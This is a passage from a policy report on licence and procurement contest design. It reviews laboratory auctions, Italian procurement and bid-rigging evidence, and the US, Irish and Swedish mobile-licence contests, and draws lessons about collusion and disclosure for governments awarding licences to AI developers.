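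Cason and colleagues also warn that sellers would have a reason to buy the secret information from officials. They suggest that the government could value several environmental benefits and change the weights from year to year, so that a leaked formula would soon be out of date. The US Conservation Reserve Program, which pays farmers to take land out of production, does this.

### Why the advice on disclosure differs

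Fugger and colleagues advise buyers to reveal more about how they will choose, while Cason and colleagues find that a buyer can do better by revealing less. Both can be right, because buyers disclose different information in the two settings.

In the conservation auction, the strongest sellers learned from disclosure that they were strong, and they raised their prices. In a contest with a secret favourite, disclosure would put pressure on the supplier that is behind. Both effects are likely in a contest for AI licences. If developers know that officials particularly value one developer's security team, that developer may offer less of everything else, but a rival may offer more.

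Unlike the suppliers with a secret favourite, the sellers in the conservation auction also learned after every round whether their offers had succeeded, though they might not know why. Sellers whose offers had just failed were 5.4 times as likely to lower their price as to raise it. They had no winning position to protect, and they could not respond to a particular rival's price cut because they could not see rivals' offers.

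This suggests that, instead of naming a provisional winner after each round, officials could privately tell each developer only whether its own offer would currently win. Developers who learn they are winning may then worsen their offers. In the conservation auction, sellers whose offers had just succeeded were 2.3 times as likely to raise their price as to lower it. A rule that applicants may improve their offers but not worsen them would prevent this. None of these experiments compared contests with and without such feedback.

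Theory gives some support for telling applicants their own quality but not their rivals'. Colucci, Doni and Valori (2011), in *Information Disclosure in Procurement Auctions with Horizontally Differentiated Suppliers*, model two suppliers with different costs whose quality only the buyer knows. They find that the buyer does best when it uses a scoring auction and either conceals quality or tells each supplier only its own. This fits the results of Haruvy and Katok, whose buyers did best when suppliers knew their own quality but not their rivals'.

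### Collusion when rivals set the standard

Under yardstick regulation, a regulator judges each firm by comparison with others, so the firms can collude by all performing badly. *Collusion under Yardstick Competition* (Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues, 2004) tested two versions of this regulation with 29 pairs of students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Each pair stayed together for 50 rounds.

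Each participant ran a local monopoly and chose a cost level from 0 to 25. Higher costs brought the participant a private benefit, as they might for a manager who would rather not work hard at cutting them. The regulator limited the price each firm could charge. In 16 pairs the limit was the other firm's cost. In the other 13 it was the average of the two firms' costs, so a firm could raise its own limit by raising its costs. Welfare in the table is the combined benefit to firms and customers, as a share of the maximum.

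| | Limit set by the other firm's cost | Limit set by the average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost level if the firms compete | 4 | 13.1 |
| Cost level under full collusion | 20 | 20 |
| Each firm's payoff per round if both compete | 144 | 353 |
| Each firm's payoff per round if both collude | 400 | 400 |
| Payoff from breaking the agreement for one round | 544 | 441 |
| Predicted welfare if the firms compete | 100% | 91% |
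| Actual welfare | 76% | 88% |
| Average number of rounds with full collusion | 27.3 | 11.3 |

The first rule is better if the firms compete, because it leads them to the ideal cost level of 4. It did worse in the experiment because more than half of the rounds ended in full collusion.

The payoffs help explain why. A firm that breaks the agreement gains once, but then loses the benefit of collusion in every later round if the other firm responds by competing. With V<sub>N</sub> for the payoff from competing, V<sub>C</sub> for the payoff from colluding and V<sub>D</sub> for the payoff from breaking the agreement, collusion can last if the firm discounts the next round at a rate below

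(V<sub>C</sub> − V<sub>N</sub>) / (V<sub>D</sub> − V<sub>C</sub>).

This comes to about 1.8 under the first rule and 1.1 under the second. The firms are more tempted to cheat under the first rule, but they also have much more to lose because competition is so unprofitable.

Potters and colleagues suggest that the first rule may also make it easier to invite a rival to collude. A firm that chooses a high cost under that rule raises only the rival's limit, so the rival can recognise the choice as cooperative. Under the average rule, the same choice might be selfish.

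In AI safety, the first rule corresponds to a pass mark that depends only on the other developers' results. With only two developers, that kind of pass mark may give them the strongest reason to underperform together. A regulator might get more safety from a rule that leaves developers a reasonable profit when they compete. The pairs in the experiment colluded less in the final rounds, when few rounds remained in which to gain from colluding. However, developers that expect to keep releasing models have no obvious final round.

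The average rule's advantage should shrink as the number of firms grows, because each firm then has less influence on the average and the two rules become almost the same. *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (2017) found in theory that having more firms of equal size can make collusion easier under a common yardstick, and its laboratory experiment suggested an even stronger effect. More rivals helped the buyer in the contests with a secret favourite, but a regulator that sets standards by comparing developers cannot assume that having more of them will reduce collusion.

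### From laboratory prices to safety commitments

Bidders in these experiments competed mainly on price, so a better offer was easy to recognise. Developers may misread changes in a rival's safety plan, which would make tacit collusion harder if, as Potters and colleagues suggest, clear signals help firms cooperate.

Losing bidders in the laboratory also paid nothing, but a developer may have to run tests or hire staff before it knows whether it will get a licence, which gives it a further reason to offer less.

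Participants earned small sums, averaging about $23 in the yardstick experiment and $25 in the conservation auction. Dillon and Tomaselli found that firms bid much less when real money was at stake, so it matters whether bidders face the consequences of their bids. The students did face them, but a company competing for a licence worth billions could spend months studying its rivals and the officials, which might help it find a way to collude or to win.

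In the contests with a secret favourite, participants also knew exactly how strong the buyer's preference was and that each supplier was equally likely to be the favourite. Real applicants must guess both, and some will think they are favoured. A computerised buyer cannot be lobbied or bribed, and its preferences do not change. The experiments therefore isolate the effect of uncertainty but leave out favouritism, which may matter just as much when officials have discretion.

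Finally, nobody could renegotiate the winning price, so a better offer was a real gain for the buyer. The same may not be true of safety promises, which officials can later relax.

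## Evidence from public procurement

Governments award far more contracts than licences, and contract records show how officials use discretion outside the laboratory. Much of the evidence comes from Italy, where officials normally have to let any qualified firm bid for contracts above a cut-off value, but can more easily choose which firms to invite for contracts below it. Contracts just above and just below the cut-off should otherwise be similar, so differences between them probably come from the discretion.

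### Repeat winners

In an early draft of *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2013) studied public works from 2000 to 2005, when the cut-off was €300,000. In the more discretionary procedure, officials invited at least 15 firms to bid discounts on the reserve price, and a formula determined the winner. Officials could decide who competed but not who won, so they had less discretion than in a beauty contest.

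The comparison fails if officials adjust a contract's value to stay below the cut-off. This seems to have happened with road works, perhaps because a road is easier to split into two contracts than a building. Coviello and colleagues therefore relied on building contracts. *Procurement with Manipulation*, a later study by the same three authors and Clarissa Lotti, found many Italian contracts valued just below such cut-offs, but only where appointed rather than elected officials ran the administration.

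Discretion made a firm more likely to win another contract from the same buyer. In the draft's main estimate, requiring an open auction cut the chance of a repeat winner by about 90%, from an average of 9.6%. Some other estimates gave about half that effect, so the size of the reduction is less certain than its direction.

Coviello and colleagues found that discretion had no clear effect on the number of bidders, the winning discount or cost overruns. In a 2016 summary for VoxEU, they reported some signs that discretion increased delays, though it seemed to shorten the work on contracts very close to the cut-off. The published version of *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (2018) concludes that discretion did not worsen the observed outcomes and may have improved them.

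The study does not distinguish between three possible causes of repeat wins. Officials may go back to firms that did good work, and in the draft, firms that had won before finished with about 15% less delay. Officials may also be favouring friends. Or the firms may have divided the buyers among themselves, as in the model by Iossa and colleagues, where each supplier keeps winning from its own buyer. The unchanged discount does not rule out collusion, because the formula that picked the winner gave firms little reason to offer their best price.

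### Connected and investigated firms

*Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, 2017) reached a less favourable conclusion. It studied a 2011 reform that raised the cut-off from €500,000 to €1 million, using data on 9,079 municipal contracts worth between €200,000 and €800,000. The reform gave officials new discretion only over the contracts above €500,000, so the smaller ones show what would probably have happened without it.

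After the reform, politically connected firms won a larger share of the affected contracts, and the winners were less productive. Baltrunaite and colleagues counted a firm as connected if one of its managers or shareholders was or had been a local politician. Fewer firms took part, but they were similar to the earlier bidders, so the change in winners seems to have come from how officials chose among bidders. The change was concentrated in smaller municipalities, in those with less educated politicians and officials, and in more corrupt areas.

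A connection does not prove that an official favoured the firm. The price discounts hardly changed, and it is unclear whether the work got worse, because municipalities with more discretion were less likely to report how their projects turned out.

Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2020), in *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*, looked for corruption more directly by linking over 200,000 Italian infrastructure contracts from 2000 to 2016 to confidential police records. They counted a firm as investigated if police had suspected at least one of its owners or top managers of corruption. Investigated firms won 17% of the contracts.

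Investigated firms were 1.9 percentage points more likely to win when officials invited fewer firms than the law required, but letting officials choose whom to invite did not by itself make these firms more likely to win. They were also 1 percentage point more likely to win when officials judged offers on other criteria as well as price. These multi-criteria contracts are the closest to a beauty contest, because the criteria can include matters of taste, such as how a design looks, and officials have wide freedom in setting the weights. In one case that reached Italy's Supreme Court in 2007, officials had written calls for tenders on the advice of the firms they favoured, for example by requiring a particular brand of machinery.

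Discretion also had benefits. Contracts judged on several criteria had smaller cost overruns, and those where officials chose whom to invite to bid had shorter delays, but the government paid higher prices in both cases.

Decarolis and colleagues compared contracts awarded by the same authority in the same year, which rules out many other explanations. But officials chose the method for each contract, and they may have invited few firms because the work was urgent. The police records also include people who were never convicted. A corrupt firm need not be colluding with its rivals, so the study is better evidence of favouritism than of bidding rings.

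The officials under investigation were 2.9 percentage points more likely than others to use one of the two riskier methods. Yet municipalities with at least one such official used those methods less often than other municipalities. Decarolis and colleagues suggest that the officials' supervisors allow less discretion where corruption is more likely. Simply comparing places with more and less discretion could therefore make discretion look safer than it is.

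Italy let officials choose which firms to invite to bid on contracts below a certain value. As it raised that limit from €300,000 to €1 million, the share of contracts awarded this way grew from 10% in 2006 to 60% in 2012. Decarolis and colleagues estimate that the change barely increased the share going to investigated firms and reduced delays by 14%. They attribute this to competition, noting that officials invited the required number of firms in 83% of these contracts. After 2011 the law required at least ten invitations for contracts between €500,000 and €1 million, a safeguard that a government choosing among four AI developers could not copy.

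### When the formula penalises good offers

Publishing a rule is not enough to produce competition, as the formula used to award many of these contracts shows. Private buyers can reject a bid that looks too good to be true, but public buyers often want a mechanical rule to prevent corruption. Italy's rule excluded unusually large discounts. Conley and Decarolis (2016), in *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions*, call this an average-bid auction. This format was compulsory from 1999 to 2006 for almost all Italian public works contracts with a reserve price below €5 million.

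The formula has four steps:

1. Rank the bids by the discount they offer, and set aside the highest 10% and the lowest 10%.
2. Take the average of the rest.
3. Take a second average, of only those remaining discounts that are above the first average.
4. Award the contract to the highest discount below the second average.

In an example from Conley and Decarolis, 50 firms offer discounts of 1%, 2% and so on up to 50%. The first average is 25.5% and the second is 35.5%, so the firm offering 35% wins. If the lowest price won, the government would get a discount of 50%.

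Firms would not keep bidding like this, however. If every other firm offers no discount, a firm that offers one is above the average and loses, while a firm that also offers none has an equal chance in a lottery. Conley and Decarolis show that when each firm controls only one bid, the only equilibrium is for every firm to offer no discount. The outcome is the same as when suppliers hold back because they do not know whom the buyer prefers, even though these firms know the rule perfectly.

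A group that controls several bids can do better by moving the average. Suppose a contract is worth €300,000 and 43 of the 50 firms offer no discount. If the other seven also offer no discount, their combined expected revenue is 7/50 of €300,000, or €42,000. If instead one offers a 1% discount and the other six offer 2%, the second average rises to 1.5%. The 1% bid wins, and the group receives €297,000.

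In 2008 a court ruled that eight cartels with 95 member firms had rigged 276 roadworks auctions in Turin between 2000 and 2003. Cartel members made up at most 10% of the firms in the market but won about 80% of the auctions in the region. Confessions and intercepted phone calls showed that members submitted extreme bids that could not win, to help another member win.

Conley and Decarolis used these auctions to evaluate two statistical tests. One measures how far a suspected group's bids shift the average that decides the winner, compared with the bids of random groups of similar firms. The other checks whether the group's members enter the same auctions unusually often. The tests detected systematic coordination in seven of the eight cartels. The court had given the eighth cartel's members lighter penalties because they rarely coordinated their bids.

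They then applied the tests to 802 auctions in northern Italy from 2005 to 2010, where no court had established who was colluding. To narrow the search, they started from firms that shared owners, managers or subcontracts. They conservatively estimated that coordinating groups affected at least 30% of the auctions. The tests cannot distinguish a ring of separate firms from one company bidding through several others it controls.

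The government probably gained from this coordination, because the groups were also competing against each other. The winning discount averaged 13%, while the theory predicts zero if each firm bids alone. The average was 29% in 232 similar auctions where the lowest price won. But those auctions were for different contracts, and a lower price can also mean worse work.

Officials awarding AI licences could make the same mistake by rejecting any promise of safety testing well above the average, since they might reasonably distrust a developer that promises far more than its rivals. Developers would then have a reason to promise little, and one that could apply through several subsidiaries might be able to move the average. Officials would do better to check whether a generous promise is credible, or to require a deposit that the developer loses if it breaks the promise.

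### Drawing the formula by lot

Under Italy's 2016 procurement code, officials drew one of five formulas by lot after firms had bid, so that firms could not know beforehand which one would apply. This was meant to make the average harder to manipulate.

Suppose officials toss a coin to choose between the formula above and a simpler one, under which the highest discount below the first average wins. With the group's seven bids from the example, the first average is only 0.075%. Under the simpler formula, the group's bid of 1% is too high, and one of the firms offering no discount wins. The coin toss therefore cuts the group's chance of winning from certainty to one half.

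But the group can adapt. If it offers 0.02% once, 1% once and 2% five times, the first average is about 0.026% and the second is 1%, so the 0.02% bid wins under both formulas. A lottery therefore needs formulas different enough that no set of bids wins under all of them. The lottery should also work better when the other firms' bids are hard to predict.

Officials can sell criteria that are merely kept secret, but they cannot sell a formula drawn by lot, because none of them knows the result in advance. The draw also makes collusion harder for a bidding ring. But if every formula penalises unusually good offers, the draw does not make firms compete, because a firm with only one bid still has little reason to offer a larger discount.

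### What farmers learned about hidden limits

The US Conservation Reserve Program has run since the 1980s and has used secrecy in different ways. Farmers offer to take land out of production and state the rent they want. In the first rounds, officials accepted eligible offers up to an unannounced regional maximum rent. The maximums changed little between rounds, so farmers worked them out and asked for rents close to them.

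Officials later began to rank offers by an index that combines environmental benefits with cost. They now tell farmers how the environmental points work, but set the weight on cost and the overall pass mark only after farmers have submitted their offers. A farmer therefore knows that planting better cover for wildlife would earn points, but cannot work out exactly how much rent to ask for.

This division seems sensible, because publishing the environmental points tells farmers what to improve, and setting the pass mark later keeps them from aiming just above it. But owners of valuable land can still see that it scores well and ask for more, as sellers did in the laboratory conservation auction. The programme's history also cannot show how much hiding the cost weight saves, because the rules and the land on offer changed at the same time.

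AI officials could publish how they score each kind of safety work and set the pass mark only after the offers are in. Farmers making offers under such a system number in the thousands, so one farmer can hardly expect the others to respond to a better offer. But if only a few AI developers compete, each could expect the others to respond. Keeping the pass mark open might therefore stop developers from aiming just above it, but it might not stop them from jointly offering less safety work than they could.

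### Detecting collusion from bids

The tests that Conley and Decarolis used are examples of statistical screens, which test for bidding patterns that competing firms would be unlikely to produce. Another screen measures the gap between the winning bid and the next one. In sealed-bid procurement auctions in Japan, surprisingly few losing bids are just above the winning price. Colluding firms in Hungary, Switzerland and Canada have produced related patterns.

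Such a gap is suspicious because a competing firm would raise its bid to exploit it. Suppose a firm can do a job for 80 and wins 40% of the time when it bids 90, for an expected profit of 4. If rivals almost never bid between 90 and 95, it could bid 94 and win nearly as often, for an expected profit of about 5.6. A firm that keeps bidding 90 is either making a mistake or not really competing. Members of a ring may leave a gap to make sure the chosen winner has the lowest bid.

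A screen of this kind can show that bids are inconsistent with competition, but it does not prove that firms made an agreement. A bidding ring that knows about the screen can also submit losing bids closer to the winning one to avoid detection.

These screens would be hard to apply to a beauty contest for AI licences. Suppose the winner offers 12 weeks of safety testing and its rival offers 6. The winner might not have won with 7 weeks, because the rival may have offered more access for evaluators or officials may have cared about something else. Nobody can calculate how a smaller offer would have changed the winner's chances without knowing how officials weigh the offers. Conley and Decarolis's bid test has the same limitation, because it requires the exact formula for choosing the winner. Their entry test doesn't require the formula, but it needs many contests, and a government may award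 only a few AI licences. Tacit collusion is even harder to detect, because developers that see no value in further testing would make the same low offers even without colluding.

Conley and Decarolis list several reasons, mostly from earlier research, why cartels are common in road contracts. For example, buyers compare bids only on price, the same firms meet often, and buyers disclose every bidder's identity and bid afterwards. Comparing bids only on price and disclosing them also make cartels easier for outsiders to detect. Choosing on many criteria and keeping the offers private may therefore discourage some explicit cartels while making the remaining ones harder to find.

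### How much to disclose about bidders

Official advice on disclosure is often more about bidders and their bids than about the selection criteria. *Auction Design Involving Government-Run Auctions and Serial Collusion* (2015), Singapore's submission to an OECD competition forum, recommends revealing as little as possible about bidders during an auction. It warns that publishing names and bids, as Singapore's own procurement website does, can help firms find cartel partners and retaliate against rivals. It also accepts that disclosure can help when the value of one licence depends on who wins the others.

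The submission mainly summarises auction theory, but it also describes a cartel that Singapore uncovered. Motor traders rigged open auctions of seized and decommissioned government vehicles between 2008 and 2011. There were few bidders and everyone could see who was taking part, so the ring quickly noticed newcomers and invited them to join.

A government can follow Singapore's advice and still publish its criteria. It can also keep a full record of the losing offers and its own scores, and give that record to the competition authority in confidence. Investigators could then compare offers across several contests without giving developers the information they would need to monitor one another.

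## Telephone licences awarded by comparing applicants

Governments award far fewer licences than contracts, so the evidence on licences comes from individual contests. Mobile telephone licences are a close precedent for AI because they were valuable, few companies could use them, and officials often chose the winners by comparing applications.

### United States: applicants become partners

In 1981 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, decided to license two cellular networks in each market. It reserved one licence for "wireline" companies, which already ran local telephone lines there, and opened the other to everyone else. According to the court decision in *MobileTel, Inc. v. F.C.C.*, the FCC hoped that only one wireline company would be eligible in most markets and so would not need a hearing. It also expected that company's quick approval to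 push applicants for the second licence to settle, because the longer they fought, the bigger the wireline company's head start would be.

When applicants did not settle, an administrative law judge compared them, mostly from written submissions. The D.C. Circuit's *Cellular Mobile Systems of Pennsylvania, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1985), an appeal over the Pittsburgh licence, sets out the FCC's published criteria. The most important was the area the network would cover at first, followed by the applicant's ability to expand. Prices, staff and maintenance seldom mattered much.

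Applicants therefore knew the criteria and their order, but were still unsure which would decide the outcome. Gregson's *Cellular licenses*, a trade-press history, quotes a lawyer for one large applicant who recalled that the deciding factors were "anybody's guess". His side bet correctly on coverage and had its engineers cover the whole of each area.

The FCC also stopped applicants from responding to each other's offers. Applications for the 30 largest markets were due on 7 June 1982, with supporting evidence. The FCC wanted to prevent "one-upmanship", in which a late applicant reads an earlier plan and promises slightly more. Such outbidding would count as healthy competition in an auction, but sealing the offers also prevented the retaliation that tacit collusion depends on.

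The Pittsburgh case shows rivalry, not collusion. Three companies applied, and MCI won with a network that would cover 89.6% of the area, against 79.3% for Cellular Mobile Systems, though the gap in population covered was much smaller (97.0% against 94.4%). The FCC called the decision close. The applicants also fought over demand forecasts, for which MCI surveyed 796 households and Cellular Mobile Systems commissioned six national studies. Cellular Mobile Systems challenged the decision in court and lost.

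In other cities, applicants made deals. The official who designed the hearings told Gregson that the FCC "almost immediately strongly urged the parties to settle". The agency had received nearly 200 applications for the 30 largest markets, and one company had sent 240 cartons of binders. By some estimates, a hearing cost each applicant several hundred thousand dollars. The average time from application to construction permit in those markets was 752 days, according to Tollin and Kirk's *The Comparative Renewal Process*.

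The settlements took several forms:

- **Los Angeles.** Four companies formed a partnership for the wireline licence. A decision of the California Public Utilities Commission (1983) describes AMPS, an AT&T company, as the general partner. GTE Mobilnet, Continental and United States Cellular were only investors, with no say in decisions. The FCC approved the partnership in March 1983.
- **New York.** Lin, Metromedia and a consortium of radio companies combined in a joint venture, which won the non-wireline licence against the remaining applicants. The D.C. Circuit's *Celcom Commc'ns Corp. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (1986) gives the details.
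- **Houston.** Cellular Mobile Systems of Texas, MCI, Houston Cellular and Charisma asked the FCC to approve a settlement of the whole market, according to the FCC's *Applications of Cellular Mobile Systems of Texas, MCI Cellular Telephone*.
- **Atlanta.** Two of the three applicants asked for approval of a settlement between themselves, as the FCC's *Applications of Celcom Communications of Georgia, Cellular Mobile Systems of Atlanta* records. The third applicant won the licence anyway. In *Celcom Communications Corporation of Georgia v. Federal Communications Commission*, the court upheld the preference that the FCC had given it for coverage.

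An example with invented numbers shows why applicants may prefer to settle. Four applicants have equal chances of winning a licence worth $40 million on the day it is granted. A hearing takes two years and costs each of them $500,000. If they discount future money at 15% a year, each expects about $7 million from the hearing, after costs. If they instead form a joint venture and get the licence immediately, each one's quarter share is worth $10 million.

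An applicant that thought it had a one-half chance of winning would expect about $14.6 million from the hearing, so it would refuse an equal share. Uncertainty about how the judge would decide therefore makes equal shares easier to accept, much as hidden preferences help rivals to hold back.

Joint ownership also removes the need to work out what a ring's winner should pay the others when nobody knows whom officials prefer, because the partners divide whatever profit the licence brings.

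Applicants reported these deals and the FCC encouraged them, so they were not secret cartels. Their effect on what applicants offered is unclear. Applicants that settled after the filing date had already written their plans in competition with each other. But a full settlement left the FCC with no rival plan to compare, so the partners had less reason to promise more than the minimum, which was reliable service to 75% of the area they had chosen within three years.

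The prospect of a settlement may also have attracted weaker applicants, because applying now gave them a claim to a share. Applications rose to more than 350 for the next 30 markets and more than 550 for the 30 after that, although the growing value of the licences alone could explain the increase.

The FCC paid little attention to how the partnerships might affect competition in other markets. In the New York case, a losing applicant pointed out that Metromedia had 50% of the city's paging market and Lin had 15%, and argued that the two would compete less hard in paging if they were partners in cellular. The FCC dismissed this argument in a footnote as "completely speculative". The court sent the case back because the FCC had not explained why it dismissed the argument.

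Later research gives some support to the worry. Parker and Roller (1997), in *Collusive Conduct in Duopolies*, found that cross-ownership and contact across many markets help explain why US cellular prices were not competitive. Settlements that made companies partners in one city and rivals in the next would have created both. But GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, found no evidence of collusive behaviour among the carriers, though it thought that having two carriers per market might provide only limited competition. In 1995 the FCC described the arrangement as less than fully competitive.

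### From hearings to lotteries and auctions

In 1984 the FCC decided to award licences outside the 30 largest markets by lottery. Commissioner James Quello defended the hearings in his *Concurring Statement* (Quello, 1984), writing that the judges in the Pittsburgh and Chicago cases had found differences between the applicants that fully justified their conclusions. He accepted lotteries for smaller markets where nobody had yet applied, but objected to imposing them on applicants who had prepared for a comparison after the FCC assured them it would not use lotteries.

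Lotteries made applying cheap. Gregson reports more than 5,100 applications for the first 30 markets where applicants knew beforehand that a lottery would decide the winner, and more than 37,000 for the final round of urban markets in 1986. The winners included a plumber and a welder who did not intend to build a network and could sell the licence to someone who did.

Applicants also coordinated in lotteries. In some coalitions, the winner kept a majority stake and hundreds of other members received small ones. Suppose 100 people have equal chances of winning a licence worth $10 million. Each gains $100,000 on average but will probably get nothing. If they all agree to share the licence equally, each is certain to get $100,000. Sharing does not raise their average gain, but it encourages more people to apply by removing the risk.

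The FCC had once encouraged settlements, but it prohibited partial ones among non-wireline applicants in rural markets. Some applicants then signed "risk sharing agreements". An FCC judge ruled in 1992 that one group had deliberately tried to get round the ban, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC Grants RSA Permits Once Called Lottery Scam*. The FCC agreed that the agreements broke the rule but let the applicants keep their licences.

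Settling did not always save time. Five companies entered the lottery for the wireline licence in Portland, Maine, and some of them made a partial settlement beforehand that divided ownership 42%, 48% and 10%. Ten years after the companies applied, the FCC had still not made a final award.

In 1985, the FCC's chairman asked Congress for the power to hold auctions. Congress granted it in 1993 for almost all spectrum licences and restricted lotteries in the same law (D.C. Circuit, 2003). When the FCC extended auctions to the remaining unserved cellular areas in 1996, it argued that auctions would quickly award licences to the companies that valued them most and recover some of the licences' value for the public.

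An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position as the FCC in 1982. If it has one licence to give, four long applications to read and too few evaluators, it will probably welcome a proposal from the applicants to share the licence. A joint venture might even be safer if the partners pool their security teams. But the regulator would never learn what each developer would have promised to beat the others.

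### Ireland: a ranking without weights

In early 1995 Ireland had one mobile operator, Eircell, which belonged to the state telephone company. The government invited applications for a second licence in March and received six. Its invitation listed eight criteria in order of importance. Officials also gave each criterion a weight, which they did not disclose to the applicants.

| Criterion, in the published order | Unpublished weight |
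|---|---|
| Credibility of the business plan and approach to the market | 30 |
| Quality and viability of the technical plan | 20 |
| Prices for customers | 18 |
| Licence fee | 11 |
| Speed and extent of coverage | 7 |
| International roaming | 6 |
| Performance guarantee | 5 |
| Efficient use of radio frequencies | 3 |

Applicants can't work out from a ranking how much each criterion counts. With eight ranked criteria, the first could make up between 12.5% and 100% of the score, and the fifth between 0% and 20%. A consortium that could build its network unusually fast could not tell whether its speed would matter. Speed turned out to be worth at most 7 points in 100, although coverage was the leading criterion in the United States and Sweden.

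At first the government let applicants offer any licence fee. The European Commission objected because Eircell had not had to pay for its licence. The government then capped the fee at 15 million Irish pounds and postponed the deadline to August, and officials moved three points of weight from the fee to customer prices. When several applicants can afford the maximum fee, it no longer separates them, and the decision depends more on criteria that need judgement, such as whether a business plan is credible.

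In October 1995 the minister responsible, Michael Lowry, announced that Esat Digifone had won. Its main backers were Telenor of Norway and Communicorp, the businessman Denis O'Brien's company. The government issued the licence in May 1996.

The Moriarty Tribunal, a judicial inquiry into payments to politicians, reported in March 2011 that Lowry had improperly influenced the licence process and given O'Brien information that helped him win. It also found that Lowry had hurried the result through without proper consideration by his cabinet colleagues, and that O'Brien had made or enabled payments to Lowry after the award.

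O'Brien denied paying Lowry and called the tribunal's report fundamentally flawed, and Lowry said it rested on opinion, not evidence. Civil servants who had run the evaluation testified that Lowry had not interfered with their decision. Michael Andersen, the Danish consultant who advised them, also defended the result. A tribunal's findings do not establish civil or criminal liability. In 2012 Ireland's Supreme Court allowed lawsuits by members of a losing consortium to go ahead.

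The Tribunal described favouritism and did not find that the six applicants had coordinated their offers. Keeping the weights secret does not protect against favouritism, and it makes inside information more valuable. Publishing the weights would have removed only part of the advantage of inside information, because an insider could still have told an applicant which parts of its business plan worried the evaluators.

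Esat Digifone built a network, as promised, and opened for business in March 1997. But the consortium that received the licence differed from the one that had applied. A company belonging to the financier Dermot Desmond had replaced several financial institutions that the application named as likely minority investors. Officials who choose an AI developer partly because they trust its owners would face a similar problem if the owners changed before the licence was issued.

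### Sweden: rivals promise too much

In 2000, Sweden offered four third-generation (3G) mobile network licences for a small fee. Ten companies applied by the September deadline. The regulator, the National Post and Telecom Agency (PTS), first checked whether each plan was financially and technically feasible. It then ranked the remaining applicants on how much of the country they would cover and how soon. Applicants therefore knew that broad, early coverage would win, but they were less certain how strictly PTS would apply the feasibility test.

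Europolitan, Hi3G, Orange and Tele2 won licences in December. Each licence required its holder to reach 8.86 million people, almost the whole population, by the end of 2003. Telia, the country's largest operator, failed the feasibility test because PTS found its technical plan inadequate. Telia appealed without success.

The similarity of these promises is better evidence of rivalry than of collusion, because they were all close to the highest possible figure. Colluding applicants would have promised less.

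The applicants competed by making promises they would have to keep only later. Suppose an applicant has a 20% chance of a licence worth 1,000 if it promises to cover 90% of the population, and a 40% chance if it promises to cover everyone. Covering the last 10% costs 600. If the applicant is certain that the regulator will enforce the promise, it expects 200 from the modest offer and 160 from the generous one, so it makes the modest offer. If it thinks the chance of enforcement is only 25%, it expects 340 from the generous offer and makes that one instead. Prat and Valletti had warned of such unrealistic plans in November 2000, a month before the Swedish decision.

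The winners soon began to share costs. The licences required each operator to reach 30% of the population with its own network but allowed it to share a network for the rest. Telia, which had no licence, returned to the market by forming a joint network company with Tele2, one of the winners. Europolitan, Hi3G and Orange set up another. The competition authority allowed both.

Like the American settlements, these ventures turned rivals into partners. But in Sweden the companies had already made their promises, so sharing lowered the cost of keeping them without weakening the offers. Sharing did leave customers with fewer independent networks than the four the contest was meant to produce.

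Orange asked PTS for more time and a lower coverage target. PTS refused, and Orange left the Swedish market without opening a 3G service. None of the other three licence holders met the 2003 deadline, though they kept building their networks and eventually reached most of the population.

The applicants' generous promises therefore had some value, but they were a poor guide for choosing between applicants. The same would be true of AI developers' promises of large safety teams or years of evaluator access after the award. Anyone with a receiver can check telephone coverage, but officials may not be able to tell whether a safety team is doing serious work. An AI regulator should probably give more weight to what applicants have already done than to what they promise.

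### The three contests compared

| | United States, 1982–84 | Ireland, 1995 | Sweden, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did applicants know about the criteria? | The criteria and their rough order | The criteria and their exact order, but not the weights | That coverage and speed would decide among feasible plans |
| Could they answer rivals' offers? | No, since all applications were due on one day | No | No |
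| Did they coordinate? | Yes in several cities, openly and with the FCC's encouragement | The Tribunal did not find that they did | No sign of it before the award; they shared networks afterwards |
| Where does the record show rivalry? | Pittsburgh, and the third applicant in Atlanta | Six consortia competed, and losers sued | Winners promised almost complete coverage |
| Were the promises kept? | Unclear; the minimum was 75% of the chosen area within three years | The network opened, but the investors had changed | Not on time, and one winner left |

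None of these contests is a clear case of applicants silently holding back because they did not know what officials wanted. But the contests do not test the model of tacit collusion described earlier, because sealed offers made retaliation impossible in all three.

### Did beauty contests or auctions bring better commitments?

The British government auctioned five 3G licences in 2000, each requiring the operator to cover 80% of the population by the end of 2007. Four operators met the deadline, and the fifth complied late, after the regulator threatened to shorten its licence. Germany's auctioned licences required 25% coverage by the end of 2003 and 50% by the end of 2005.

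The Swedish contest produced far more ambitious commitments than either auction, while Britain's more modest requirement was easier to meet. This comparison does not show which method led to better networks, because Sweden is heavily forested and sparsely populated, equipment arrived late everywhere, and the telecommunications industry ran short of money soon after the awards. The British figure was also a minimum set by the government, so it is weak evidence of what bidders would have offered if officials had asked them to compete on coverage.

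Madden, Bohlin and Tran (2013), in *Spectrum licensing and flexible beauty contest designs*, analysed 3G beauty contests statistically. They conclude that regulators used their flexibility to pursue wider networks, first through operators' commitments and then through the conditions in the tender documents. More competitive contests were also more likely to end with a licence being assigned. Their results support beauty contests as a way to ask for coverage, though operators may not build the networks they commit to.

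France offered four 3G licences in a beauty contest, each for a fixed fee of almost €5 billion, and only two companies applied. With fewer applicants than licences, neither company had a rival to beat, and no choice of criteria could have changed that. The government later cut the fee to €619 million plus a share of revenue. A contest can also pick a company that is slow to start service. In Spain, a newcomer called Xfera won a licence in March 2000 but did not open its network until December 2006.

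High auction prices may also have done harm. Burguet Verde quotes an industry consultant who blamed them for debts that left companies unable to borrow for their networks. The quote is one practitioner's opinion, used to illustrate a theory rather than to test it.

Auctions did not reliably prevent collusion either. *The Dutch UMTS-Auction* (Eric van Damme, 2002) describes the sale of five 3G licences in the Netherlands, which already had five mobile operators. Only six companies bid. In the opening phase, five of them passed up their turn, which drove the minimum price to zero and raised suspicions of tacit collusion. The five incumbents won all the licences. The only newcomer complained that an incumbent's threats had stopped it from bidding further. The competition authority investigated allegations of collusion after the auction.

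Van Damme's rough estimate shows why so few newcomers came. After paying for the network, an established operator with a third of 6 million customers could expect a licence to be worth about €5 billion, while a newcomer with a tenth of the market and higher building costs could expect about €0.5 billion. In an open auction with as many licences as established operators, the newcomer would almost certainly lose.

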